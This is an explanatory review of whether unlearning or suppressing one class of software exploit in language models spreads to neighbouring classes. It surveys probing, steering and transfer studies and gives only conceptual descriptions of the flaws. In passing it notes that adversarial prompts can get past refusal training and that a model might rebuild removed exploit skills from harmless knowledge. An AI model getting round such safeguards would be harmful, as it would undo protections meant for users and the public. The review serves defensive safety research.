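# Does Unlearning or Suppressing One Class of Exploit Carry Over to Neighboring Classes?

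## What is a class of exploit, and what would it mean for its removal to spread?

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and coding assistants, learn to program from collections of text and code. Those collections also cover how software fails and how people attack it, so a model trained on them can help a user repair a flaw or exploit it. Developers would like to keep the first ability and block the second. One proposal is to make a model worse at chosen attack skills while leaving its other abilities intact. Whether this works depends on how closely each attack skill is tied to the model's other skills. Removing the ability to exploit one kind of flaw may also weaken the model's ability to exploit similar flaws, leave that ability unchanged, or make the model worse at harmless programming.

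### Three kinds of flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what it should not. An exploit is a working attack that uses such a flaw, and an exploit class is a group of exploits that use the same kind of vulnerability. Two of the best-known classes target the way a program handles memory, and a third targets its database.

A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a fixed-size block of memory, called a buffer, than the buffer can hold, and the surplus spills into the memory next to it. Often the program just crashes. In worse cases, an attacker who controls the surplus can take over the program by overwriting data that control what it does. According to MITRE's *CWE-119*, a public reference entry on this family of errors, some specialists use the term only for writing past the end of a buffer, while others use it for any read or write outside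 the buffer's boundaries. Here it has the narrower meaning.

A use-after-free flaw occurs when a program gives a block of memory back to the system but later keeps using the old address, even though the block may by then belong to another part of the program. According to MITRE's *CWE-416*, this can corrupt data, crash the program, leak sensitive information or let an attacker run their own code. Use-after-free and buffer overflow are both memory-safety flaws, and they occur mostly in languages such as C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand.

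SQL injection exploits a flaw in how a program builds queries in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, rather than a memory error. If the program pastes whatever a user typed into a query, and that text contains SQL, the database may run it as a command. MITRE's *CWE-89* describes the fault as a failure to neutralize special elements in the input, so that data are treated as instructions.

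The numbers in those titles come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard public catalogue of vulnerability types, which the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. Its entries are called weaknesses, which MITRE's *New to CWE* defines as conditions that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. The catalogue records recurring kinds of mistake and leaves individual flaws in particular products to other lists. Version 5.0, released on October 28, 2026, holds 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Of the three examples, SQL injection ranked second and out-of-bounds write (the core of a buffer overflow) fifth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), and use-after-free also made the top ten, as SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* reported.

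### What makes two classes neighbors

Neighboring classes can be defined as those in the same CWE family, but which classes share a family depends on which of MITRE's arrangements is used. The full catalogue is a hierarchy, with abstract weaknesses at the top and specific ones below. In it, use-after-free is a child of expired pointer dereference, which means using a stored memory address that is no longer valid. MITRE's *CWE-825*, the page for that entry, lists two parents for it, the buffer-error family, which also contains out-of-bounds write, and a family for using any resource after its expiration or release. This makes use-after-free and buffer overflow relatives. But MITRE also publishes a simplified arrangement for labeling real vulnerabilities, in which use-after-free is directly under the expiration family and has no link to buffer errors. MITRE warns that the community may not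 agree on how pointer errors and buffer errors relate. Whether an effect "stayed within the family" can therefore depend on which arrangement the researcher chose.

Two classes can also be close because analysts find both with the same reasoning. In the expiration family, for example, MITRE lists expired pointers alongside cryptographic keys used past their expiration date and login sessions that stay open too long. The keys and sessions have almost no technology in common with memory management, but an analyst checks for all three by asking whether something that was valid earlier is still valid now.

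It is harder to say how close SQL injection is to the memory flaws. In *From Generalist to Specialist*, Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and colleagues (2024) trace SQL injection to missing checks on user input and out-of-bounds reading to missing checks on buffer limits. They argue that a single label of "vulnerable code" oversimplifies such different flaws. They are surely right at the level of code. More abstractly, the two look more alike, since in both cases outside input can reach a sensitive place without a proper check, and the CWE entry on buffer errors lists improper input validation among the mistakes that can lead to them. Only experiments on models can show whether a model's skills follow the code or the more abstract pattern.

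A third kind of closeness comes from the stage of an attack. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, divide a cyberattack into four stages:

1. reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target;
2. weaponization and vulnerability discovery;
3. exploitation, in which the attacker launches the exploit;
4. post-exploitation, which is mostly about keeping control of the machine without anyone noticing.

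Work at a given stage uses shared tools, whatever the flaw. For example, a model that could no longer read compiled machine code would presumably get worse at both memory classes but not much worse at website flaws.

The second stage in that list combines two skills that need separating here. Vulnerability finding is locating a flaw in software, and exploit development is turning a known flaw into a working attack. Defenders need vulnerability finding every day, because they can't repair a flaw until someone finds it. Exploit development also helps defenders, since a working attack proves that a flaw is serious, but it is much closer to what a criminal wants. The two skills also require different knowledge. Modern operating systems place programs at unpredictable memory addresses and block code from running in areas meant for data, so someone who has found an overflow may still be far from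 a reliable attack. The same defenses hinder use-after-free attacks, but they don't affect the step in which a database treats data as a command. Overflows and use-after-free flaws may therefore be closer neighbors in exploit development than in vulnerability finding, and a test that mixes the two skills could miss this.

### Four ways to take a skill away

Developers' tools for making a model less useful to attackers differ in their aims. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish *removal*, which tries to rid a model of the influence of certain data, from *suppression*, which tries to keep certain content out of its outputs. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. For example, a model may still hold a suppressed skill in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training.

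Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. The developer assembles a forget set, the material that the model should lose, and usually a retain set, the material that it should keep. Ideally the result would behave like a model that had never seen the forget set, which is how Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of these methods, define the task. In practice many methods train the model further on a two-part objective,

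$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

where the training process tries to make *L* as small as possible. The first term pushes the model away from the forget set, the second holds its behavior steady on the retain set, and the number λ sets the balance between them. In the simplest version the forget term is ordinary training in reverse, so that the model becomes less likely to produce the forget text. Other versions scramble the internal activations, the intermediate values that the model computes as it reads such text. For the question of spread, the important thing about this formula is what it leaves out. If buffer overflow is in the forget set and use-after-free is in neither set, no term in the objective governs what happens to use-after-free, and it ends up wherever the training happens to take it.

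Although "unlearning" implies removal, not every method called that attempts it. In their survey, Ren and colleagues classify reversed training as an attempt at removal and the redirecting of internal activations as suppression. Li and colleagues, however, presented their own redirecting method as removing knowledge. Ren and colleagues add that many methods meant for removal may in practice work like suppression, so a method's intended effect is weak evidence of what it did to the model.

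In refusal training, the developer pairs requests for, say, a working exploit with answers that decline, and trains the model on the pairs. This is suppression by design, because the model learns when to withhold an answer and the training doesn't specifically target the knowledge behind it. As Li and colleagues point out, users can get past refusals with adversarial prompts, which are inputs crafted to defeat the safeguard. Spread here means that the model also refuses requests about other classes of exploit. A model that learns to refuse requests about SQL injection may start to refuse requests about buffer overflow, even though its understanding of buffer overflow could be fully intact.

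External filters check the user's request before it reaches the model (an input filter) or the answer before it reaches the user (an output filter). Often the filter is a second, smaller model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. This is also suppression, of the simplest kind, since the main model is unchanged. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter has to recognize whatever it blocks, so the knowledge stays somewhere in the overall system. Whether a filter for one exploit class also catches neighboring classes depends entirely on the filter. A filter works only when people reach the model through it, so it doesn't help once a developer has released the weights for anyone to run.

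Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training data. Of the four, it has the best claim to be removal, because text left out of training cannot have shaped the model's weights. Filtering after a model has been trained means training a new one from scratch, which is very expensive. Filtering also works on documents, but a model may learn a skill by combining many documents, none of them suspicious. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this problem with Spider-Man. A developer who deletes the copyrighted pictures may still have photographs of people in Halloween costumes, but deleting everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colors red and blue would remove far more than intended. The security equivalent would be a developer who drops every page on buffer overflows but keeps the manuals on how C programs use memory. Dropping the manuals too would remove much of the model's ability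 to write C.

### Putting a number on spread

*Transfer* is a change in an untargeted exploit class that an intervention on another class has caused. As a ratio, it is the drop in the untargeted class divided by the drop in the targeted one:

$$\text{transfer from } A \text{ to } B = \frac{B_{\text{before}} - B_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}$$

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn buffer overflow and tests it before and after with four-option multiple-choice questions. The scores below, in percent correct, are invented to show the arithmetic.

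| Skill tested | Before | After | Drop | Drop ÷ drop in overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow (target) | 70 | 30 | 40 | – |
| Use-after-free | 68 | 52 | 16 | 0.40 |
| SQL injection | 72 | 70 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Secure coding | 75 | 68 | 7 | 0.175 |

For every ten points lost on overflow, the model lost four on use-after-free and half a point on SQL injection. The last row gives the same ratio for a skill the developer wanted to keep, where it measures *collateral loss*, a drop in harmless or defensive skill from the same intervention. In this made-up case, the harm to defenders outweighed the benefit of the spread to SQL injection.

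The ratio is hard to interpret when a class starts near chance or when scores change little. Blind guessing on four-option questions gets 25% of them right, so a score of 30 on overflow means the skill is nearly gone. A class that started at 35 could lose only ten points before reaching chance, and against a 40-point drop in the target its ratio could never go much above 0.25, even if the model had lost the skill completely. With 200 questions, a score near 70 has a standard error of about three points, which is larger than the two-point change in SQL injection. A small drop in the target is worse, because it is the denominator. If overflow had fallen by only four points, noise in the other scores could have produced almost any ratio. The ratio also depends on which class is unlearned. Unlearning use-after-free might affect overflow more or less than the reverse, so each direction has to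 be tested separately.

### Why spread is both wanted and feared

Nobody can list every attack that a model should lose. The CWE alone has hundreds of entries, each covering countless particular flaws, and attackers keep finding more. Any forget set is therefore a sample, and a method that erased only the sample would be close to useless. Li and colleagues accordingly aim to unlearn a whole distribution of hazardous knowledge from limited examples. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) also warn, in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, that a model may rebuild a lost skill from harmless parts, for instance by reconstructing exploits from basic programming concepts. If a model loses overflow but keeps use-after-free and everything it can infer about memory, it may be able to reconstruct overflow exploits fairly easily. Some spread looks necessary just to make the original removal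 last.

Defensive skill is also closely related to any given class of exploit, quite possibly more closely than the next exploit class is. To avoid writing a buffer overflow, a programmer has to understand what one is. Barez and colleagues fear that removing a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities could leave a model unable to spot and avoid similar ones in new code. That would do more harm than good in a coding assistant that writes far more software than it attacks. Li and colleagues concede that in cybersecurity unlearning "may harm defenders as much as attackers", and they suggest that developers give the public the unlearned model and keep the original for approved users such as security professionals. That is sensible, but it controls who can use each model and leaves open whether a model can lose the offensive skill and keep the defensive one.

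Much of the disagreement is about whether what an attacker needs overlaps more with what other attackers need than with what defenders need. If it does, an intervention against one class of exploit could spread to others without spreading to defensive work. If the overlap with defensive work is just as large, better methods will not help much.

A study has to distinguish four outcomes that can all look like success on the targeted class. The effect may be narrow, lowering the overflow score and leaving every other row of the table unchanged. It may spread to neighboring classes, as in the invented scores, where use-after-free drops and SQL injection hardly changes. The kind of neighborhood would then matter, because family, reasoning and attack stage predict different patterns. The effect may cover all of cybersecurity, in which case SQL injection would drop about as far as use-after-free.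 Or the model may have got worse at secure coding and at subjects unrelated to security, in which case a high transfer ratio reflects general damage. A single average over all cyber questions is not enough to distinguish most of these outcomes.

Any of those patterns can also be misleading, because a lower score may mean that the model has lost the skill or only that it no longer shows it. To tell which, researchers have to look for the skill in the model's internal activations, or retrain the model on part of what it seems to have lost and check whether the rest comes back.

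## Do models represent different kinds of vulnerability in a shared way?

As a language model reads code, each of its layers (successive stages of computation) produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. These activations may contain one general signal for risky code, whatever the flaw, and damaging that signal could weaken a model on many exploit classes at once. If each kind of flaw has its own signal instead, a developer could perhaps remove one without affecting the others.

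*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It studies eight open models with 6.7 billion to 15 billion weights, including versions of Qwen2.5, CodeLlama and StarCoder2, using three collections of 423, 1,618 and 4,101 pairs of C functions. Each pair holds a vulnerable function and its patched version, which share a purpose and mostly the same style. Comparing them cancels out many differences between programs that are unrelated to security.

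### How to find a direction

A direction is a line in activation space along which some property varies. Researchers have found directions for quite different things, including a model's tendency to refuse requests. To find one for vulnerability, Melo and colleagues average the activations of the vulnerable functions, average those of the patched functions, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length one:

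$$\hat{d} = \frac{\bar{v} - \bar{s}}{\lVert \bar{v} - \bar{s} \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the vulnerable average and $\bar{s}$ the secure one. They repeat this at each layer, then test the direction on pairs not used in the averages. For each test pair, they subtract the patched version's activations from the vulnerable version's and take the dot product of the result with the direction. If it is positive, the vulnerable version lies farther along the direction, and the pair counts as aligned. *Per-pair alignment* is the percentage of test pairs that are aligned.

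Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the direction were (0.8, 0.6). In one test pair, the vulnerable version's activation minus the patched version's is (2, −1). The score is 2 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0.6 = +1.0, so the pair counts as aligned. In another pair, the difference is (−1, 1) and the score is −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2. That pair does not count as aligned, because the patched version scores as the riskier of the two. Alignment across these two pairs would be 50%, the same as the average for a random direction.

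In the real data, the direction ranked 87–88% of pairs correctly from layer 3 to layer 23, and about 70% at the last layer examined. Averages for different groups of models were between 83% and 86%. The direction also hardly changed until the last layer. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged 0.993 between layers before dropping to about zero at the last one.

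### Different types, similar repairs

Melo and colleagues also tested whether the models distinguish one type of flaw from another. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Each probe sorted vulnerable functions into two CWE types, such as SQL injection and buffer overflow. The median AUROC across pairs of types was 0.877. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random function of one type than to a random function of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

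Similar memory flaws were the exception, with scores of 0.58 to 0.72. Some of that may come from the labels, since an out-of-bounds write could reasonably be labeled as such or as a broader buffer error. Still, the scores are roughly what one would expect if the model represented closely related CWEs in similar ways. However, the probes were given only vulnerable code and could have sorted it by its purpose, such as querying a database or copying memory. They would presumably have sorted the patched versions almost as well.

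A further test by Melo and colleagues suggests some overlap between representations, unlike the results so far. They fitted a direction on one family of flaws and used it to rank pairs from another. The families were memory safety, injection, resource leaks (failing to release memory or other resources) and information disclosure. A direction fitted on memory flaws ranked 83.9% of information-disclosure pairs and 80.0% of resource-leak pairs correctly, against 50% by chance. The average over all combinations was also 83.9%. Accuracy was lower between injection and the other families, at 70–75%. The test did not change any model, so these percentages do not measure transfer in the sense of the ratio defined earlier.

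The two results are compatible. A function's type may largely determine its position in activation space, while repairing the function moves it a short distance in a similar direction wherever it started.

A third result also fits that picture. Despite the high alignment, a linear probe that had to label isolated functions as vulnerable or secure, without the other half of the pair, reached an AUROC of only 0.648 at best. A small neural network did no better. Similarly, almost anyone is a little taller in shoes than barefoot, but it is hard to tell from a stranger's height whether they are wearing shoes, because people's heights differ by much more than the thickness of a sole. Melo and colleagues describe vulnerability as a "paired relational signal", but a small, fairly consistent shift on top of large differences between functions would produce the same numbers.

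Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) found the same mixture of general and specific signals in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*. They computed security directions separately from Python, C++ and Java examples. Across five models, the cosine similarities between languages ranged from 0.58 to 0.95, which is high for spaces with thousands of dimensions. They then sorted the insecure examples into four groups: unsafe evaluation of text as code, unsafe deserialization (rebuilding a program's objects from untrusted data), memory errors and poor input validation. A simple classifier using a two-number summary of the activations reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.72 at layer 14. The paper says these types emerge in layers 20 to 25, after the general signal, but the classifier scored only 0.44 to 0.48 there, so it is unclear whether the general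 signal or the distinction between types emerges first.

A stricter test gave weaker results. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained a probe for each of five open models on Python functions with four types of flaw: SQL injection, command injection, cross-site scripting (planting a script in a page that other people will view) and path traversal (getting a program to open files outside the folder it should use). Wiryadi tested the probes on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, whereas earlier probing work such as *LPASS* (2025), on compressed models, had trained and tested on the same types. Wiryadi's probes ranked the vulnerable function above its fix in 61–67% of cases, which is better than chance but far below 84%.

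The gap has several possible explanations, since the languages, data and probes all differ. One is that Wiryadi kept each software project entirely in either the training or the test data, while Melo and colleagues split their data by pair, so functions from one project could appear in both sets, and a direction can pick up a project's coding style. Another is the choice of training types, since all four involve untrusted input, and injection was also the family with the weakest connections in Melo and colleagues' results. In preliminary runs, types found mainly in C and C++ scored at chance, and Wiryadi leaves open whether the language, the sample size or the type of flaw was responsible.

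Sparse autoencoders might eventually give a clearer answer. These are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) uses such features to train simple classifiers that flag buggy Java functions, which tests whether a signal for bugs exists. To test for sharing, researchers could measure how many of the same features respond to overflows, use-after-free flaws and SQL injection.

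### From a shared direction to shared removal

It is tempting to conclude that if two exploit classes share a direction, removing one will weaken the other. That inference needs at least five premises:

1. The direction tracks vulnerability, and not something else that patches change.
2. The classes use the same direction, or nearly the same one.
3. The model relies on the direction when it reads or writes code.
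4. The model also relies on it to develop exploits.
5. Removing one class damages the shared direction, and not just whatever is peculiar to that class.

The 84% figure is weaker evidence that the direction tracks vulnerability than it seems. Every pair in Melo and colleagues' data consists of code before and after an edit, and they warn that the direction may partly capture "general code-change signals". Patches often add a check or tidy a function. If the direction separated tidier code from less tidy code, it would carry over from one family of flaws to another, because every family contains patches. Testing it on pairs from ordinary refactoring, where programmers restructure code without changing what it does, could settle this. Such data are scarce, and the C++ collection that Melo and colleagues cite has 16 examples.

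They checked whether length affected the results, since the vulnerable functions in their main collection were 20% longer on average. After they removed the part of the activations that length could predict, the best scores for isolated functions stayed at 0.64 to 0.66. This is reassuring about the probe on isolated functions but less informative about the rankings within pairs, where a small effect of length would matter more.

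Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, mostly avoid the problem of edits. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same programming request ten times and paired its secure answers with its insecure ones, so neither answer is a patch of the other. Probes at the best layers still told the two apart with 71–87% accuracy for each of five CWE types, so there is probably a security signal apart from the traces of editing. But Yan and Yao fitted a new probe for each type and did not try one type's direction on another, so their results don't show whether the model represents the types in a shared way.

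Per-pair alignment also gives limited evidence of how similar the directions are, because it records only whether a score is positive. Suppose every pair in a second family has the difference (2, −1). The earlier direction, (0.8, 0.6), ranks all of them correctly, for a cross-family alignment of 100%, but the second family's own direction is about 63 degrees away from it. If a developer erased everything along (0.8, 0.6), the second family's difference would change from (2, −1) to (1.2, −1.6), which still has 89% of its original length. A new probe could tell the vulnerable and patched versions apart as easily as before. An alignment of 84% could therefore occur whether the overlap between families is large or quite small.

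Work with separate directions suggests that the overlap is partial. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) computed one correction for each of nine CWE types and applied it only when a probe detected a risk of that type. This raised the share of secure programs from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model from 76.8% to 85.7%. To check the method, they reversed all nine corrections and added them together, which should have made the code less secure. For that model, the share of secure programs hardly fell under two ways of computing the corrections and rose under the other two. They guess that some of the corrections cancel each other out, but they did not measure this directly. If they are right, the nine corrections do not all share one direction, because copies of a single direction would have reinforced each other.

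A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, so even a perfectly shared direction might have no effect on the code the model writes. Yan and Yao tested which attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, do affect that code. For each CWE type, they took the 256 heads from which a probe could best tell whether code was secure and switched them off one at a time. A head's rank by probe accuracy had almost no correlation with its effect on the model's preference for secure code. For every type, the most influential head ranked no higher than about 64th.

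Yan and Yao reduced the share of answers with cross-site scripting flaws by 2 percentage points when they added a security direction at the heads the probes had picked, and by 37 points when they added it at the heads with the largest causal effect. Using the latter heads also reduced the share of answers that worked by 12 points, so they added a second direction for correct code. The table gives their results with both directions, in percent of answers.

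| Type of flaw | Insecure before | Insecure after | Working before | Working after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 | 0.0 | 58.8 | 94.1 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 3.9 | 90.2 | 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 | 37.2 | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| Path traversal | 32.9 | 30.0 | 72.9 | 61.4 |
| Poor certificate checks | 5.9 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 60.8 |

These results are best cases, since Yan and Yao chose the settings for each type on the test questions themselves, with only 51 to 70 questions per type. Even so, one method almost eliminated two types of flaw but had almost no effect on path traversal. Ordinary training on secure examples of all five types reduced insecure answers for three types and increased them for the other two. If a single mechanism controlled all five, the results should have been more alike.

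*Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) also provides causal evidence on how a smaller model recognizes flaws. It traced how Gemma-2-2b, a 2-billion-weight model from Google, classified 472 C and C++ functions from nine CWE categories. The model relied mainly on attention heads that respond to safe coding patterns, and classified code as vulnerable when those heads were inactive. This mechanism could easily serve many classes at once. Switching off 20 neurons in one layer cut detection of vulnerable functions by half, and replacing the activations of layer 11 with their averages cut it from 100% to 6%. Guessing between the two possible answers would have detected about half, so the altered model must have called nearly every vulnerable function safe. That could be a shift in its default answer as much as a lost skill. The effects also differed by vulnerability type.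 Out-of-bounds writes affected activations most strongly at layer 2, while double frees (releasing the same memory twice) still had a strong effect at layer 14. The paper suggests that the model needs deeper layers to follow what happens to a variable over time.

Two experiments come closer to testing whether an intervention spreads. Wendlinger and colleagues added a single security direction, computed from 50 Python examples, to the activations of six models as they wrote code. On 91 tasks covering 34 CWE types in Python, C and C++, the share of programs that were both secure and working rose by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points compared with the unsteered models. So a general direction can modestly affect what a model does. But these gains are averages over all the tasks, so they could come from a large effect on a few CWE types or a small effect on all 34.

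Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, tested whether directions learned from some vulnerability types also work on others. Their directions are in the space of a model's weights instead of its activations. They trained one copy of a model to prefer secure code and another to prefer vulnerable code, using 803 pairs from nine CWE types. They subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights to get a secure and an insecure direction, then moved the original model along the secure direction and away from the insecure one. They tested the result on 12 tasks from four CWE types that were not in the training pairs. In six models, the share of programs that were both secure and working rose by 2.0 to 39.1 percentage points.

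This is weaker evidence of spread than it appears, for two reasons. First, one of the untrained types is the general buffer-error entry, whose children, out-of-bounds read and out-of-bounds write, were both in the training data. The benchmark's tasks for the parent and child entries can be nearly identical, and both include returning the value at an array position that the user chooses. Second, and more importantly, much of the gain came from more programs working rather than from working programs becoming more secure. In the model with the 39.1-point gain, the share of programs that worked rose from 41.7% to 80.8%, while the share of working programs that were secure rose only from 88.0% to 93.8%. In another model, the secure share of working programs hardly changed, from 91.6% to 91.7%, although the overall score rose by 18 points.

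None of these studies measures exploitation. The probes detect risky code, and the steering experiments change how securely a model writes code. Exploit development requires additional knowledge, which could depend on quite different representations. A shared direction is thus more relevant to vulnerability finding than to exploit development, and even there the evidence does not extend to the models that matter most. Melo and colleagues tested eight models released in 2023 and 2024, and acknowledge that larger ones may organize the same information differently. They also note that newer models have found previously unknown flaws in real systems on their own. Such a model can reason over many steps and use the rest of a project, while the probes process one function at a time, without context.

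The premise that removal would damage the shared part may be the weakest of the five. A developer who unlearns overflow exploits will usually want to keep secure coding, and will put examples of it in the retain set. The shared direction is the difference between vulnerable and secure code, and Wendlinger and colleagues improved the security of six models' code by adding a direction of this kind. If a model relies on that direction to write secure code, training on the retain set should tend to protect it. Unlearning would then mostly affect whatever is specific to overflows, and the model would keep its ability to exploit the neighboring classes. If unlearning destroyed the shared direction anyway, it could weaken that ability, but it would probably make the model worse at secure coding too.

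## Does skill learned on one kind of vulnerability carry over to others?

Experiments on learning offer indirect evidence about unlearning. If training on buffer overflows also makes a model better at finding use-after-free flaws, the two skills probably share some part that the training improved. Removing one skill might damage that shared part and weaken the other. Such experiments are fairly common because developers want vulnerability detectors to work on kinds of flaws absent from their training data.

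### Testing on types left out of training

Researchers usually leave some CWE types out of the training data and then test the trained model on them. Ideally, they test the model on both the trained and held-out types before and after training, so they can calculate a learning version of the transfer ratio, which is the gain on held-out types divided by the gain on trained types. A high score on held-out types after training does not by itself show transfer, because a language model's pretraining data covers many vulnerability types and the model may already have been good at detecting the held-out ones.

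Even a real gain can come from something other than shared skill. The CWE has separate entries for overflows in the stack and the heap, two regions of a program's memory, but these differ little for a model trained on one of them. The same function, or a near copy of it, may appear in both the training and test data. Or the model may learn a quirk of the dataset, such as vulnerable functions being longer than safe ones, which helps with every type in that dataset.

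Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, show how serious such problems are. They combined seven public datasets containing 304,726 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, of which 100,745 remained after they removed duplicates and contradictory pairs within each dataset. In BigVul, a widely used dataset, the "vulnerable" and "fixed" versions were identical in 94% of pairs. The researchers then built BenchVul, a test set with 50 vulnerable functions and their fixes for each of 25 dangerous CWE types. UniXcoder, a small code model trained on BigVul, correctly classified 77.6% of the BigVul functions set aside for testing but only 51.9% of those in BenchVul, where guessing gives 50%. It flagged 91% of BenchVul's vulnerable functions, but also about 87% of the safe ones.

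The drop mostly measures transfer between datasets rather than between vulnerability types. BigVul and BenchVul differ in their projects, programming languages and label quality as well as in their mix of types, and any of these differences could have caused it. Language is probably not the main reason, since accuracy was still only 55.2% on BenchVul's C and C++ functions. In the same study, accuracy rose when UniXcoder was trained on TitanVul, a cleaned-up collection of 38,863 vulnerable functions and their fixes. It scored 58.4% on TitanVul's own test functions and 76.7% on BenchVul. TitanVul and BenchVul draw on the same seven datasets, so the model had probably seen most of BenchVul's types in training.

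Adding synthetic examples to TitanVul raised the BenchVul score further, to 87.4%. But the researchers used the same language-model pipeline to write some of BenchVul's examples, for vulnerability types with too few real ones. Although the two sets do not overlap, the trained model may have learned the pipeline's style, and any resulting gain could easily be mistaken for transfer.

### What a specialist picks up about its neighbors

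An older experiment bears more directly on neighboring types. In 2024, Al Atiiq and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-weight model, DeepSeek-Coder, as a separate classifier for each of five common CWE types, and trained one general classifier on all types together. If the types taught the model much about one another, the general classifier should have had an advantage, since it had far more examples. However, when each specialist faced the general classifier on its own type, four of the five specialists had the higher F1 score. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, with recall *R*, the share of vulnerable functions that the classifier flags:

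$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The specialist scored 0.846 on use-after-free, and the general classifier scored 0.739. The general classifier was slightly ahead only on improper input validation, a very broad category.

The specialists' advantage came largely from fewer false alarms. For out-of-bounds reads, the specialist found 137 of 150 flaws and the general classifier found 136, but the specialist wrongly flagged 22 of 150 safe functions, while the general classifier wrongly flagged 45. So training on the other types hardly affected how many of these flaws the model found. On a mixed test set, the general classifier did better than any specialist.

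Al Atiiq and colleagues also counted how many functions with other types of vulnerability each specialist flagged. The table shows the percentage flagged by each of three specialists, calculated from those counts.

| Classifier trained on | Out-of-bounds reads | Out-of-bounds writes | Use-after-free | Safe functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds reads | 91 | 39 | 14 | 15 |
| Out-of-bounds writes | 63 | 91 | under 19 | 26 |
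| Use-after-free | 18 | under 10 | 84 | 15 |

The last column is the baseline, because a classifier that flags 15% of safe functions should also flag about 15% of functions whose flaws it can't detect. The classifier for out-of-bounds reads flagged 39% of out-of-bounds writes, well above its baseline, but only 14% of use-after-free flaws, so what it learned apparently carried over to writes but not to use-after-free. Carryover was stronger from writes to reads, where the classifier scored 36 points above its baseline, than from reads to writes, where the margin was 25 points. These results fit MITRE's simplified arrangement, in which use-after-free has no link to buffer errors, and the finding by Melo and colleagues that probes struggle to tell similar memory flaws apart.

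But the classifiers may have recognized the kind of code instead of the flaw. Out-of-bounds reads and writes both occur in functions that work with arrays, while the safe functions used for the baseline were of every kind. Testing the classifier for reads on repaired versions of the same functions would help show whether it had learned to detect missing checks or only code that uses arrays.

### Training a model to reason

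Those classifiers gave a verdict directly. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, to write out an analysis first. They had two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, analyze each training function eight times, and kept the shortest analysis that reached the right answer. Where every attempt failed, they gave the larger models handwritten advice about that type of flaw and tried again. They trained the smaller model on the resulting analyses, then on condensed versions. The function-level training data covered 18 CWE types in Python and 31 in C and C++. The test data also included types that were not in the training data, six in Python and 14 in C and C++.

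The table gives F1 scores for the finished model and two comparison models. One learned to answer without analysis, and the other learned from the larger models' raw analyses, including those with wrong answers.

| Training | Python, all types | Python, unseen types | C, all types | C, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered analyses (VulnLLM-R) | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Answers only | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 |
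| Raw analyses | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 |

Nie and colleagues report that the answers-only model's F1 score is 37.6% lower in Python and 12.9% lower in C on unseen types than on all types. In absolute terms, the drops are 0.300 and 0.101. The gap between trained and unseen types must be somewhat larger, because "all types" includes the unseen ones. On unseen types, VulnLLM-R scores higher than the answers-only model by 0.222 in Python and 0.093 in C. On the full test sets, VulnLLM-R scores lower in both languages, although the paper's main text describes it as the better model overall.

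The near-identical Python scores suggest almost complete transfer, but the comparison lacks Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the unseen types before training. Nie and colleagues argue that the model's poor overall performance shows that the skill came from their training. But Qwen may already have known something about the unseen types, and training on bare answers may have damaged that knowledge while training on analyses left it intact. That would produce the same gap between the two trained models.

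Scoring may also explain part of the gap. The models had to name the type of flaw as well as detect it. A model trained to answer only with one of 18 Python types may keep choosing from those 18, and would then get no credit on an unseen type even when it detected a flaw. Writing an analysis makes it easier to name a new type. The held-out types may also have appeared in training. In one analysis that Nie and colleagues print, their model rules out null-pointer errors, overflows and use-after-free before it calls a function safe. If the larger models did the same, the training text could have discussed types that never occurred as labels.

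In C, VulnLLM-R's higher score on unseen types probably means that those types were easier or that a larger share of their test functions were vulnerable, which raises F1 by itself. The Python result probably rests on few functions, since the whole test set has 142 and six of its 24 types would account for only about 36 if the functions were evenly spread. VulnLLM-R also scored 0.870 on Java, a language absent from its training, but every Java test came from Juliet, a suite of artificial test programs whose C and C++ versions were in the training data.

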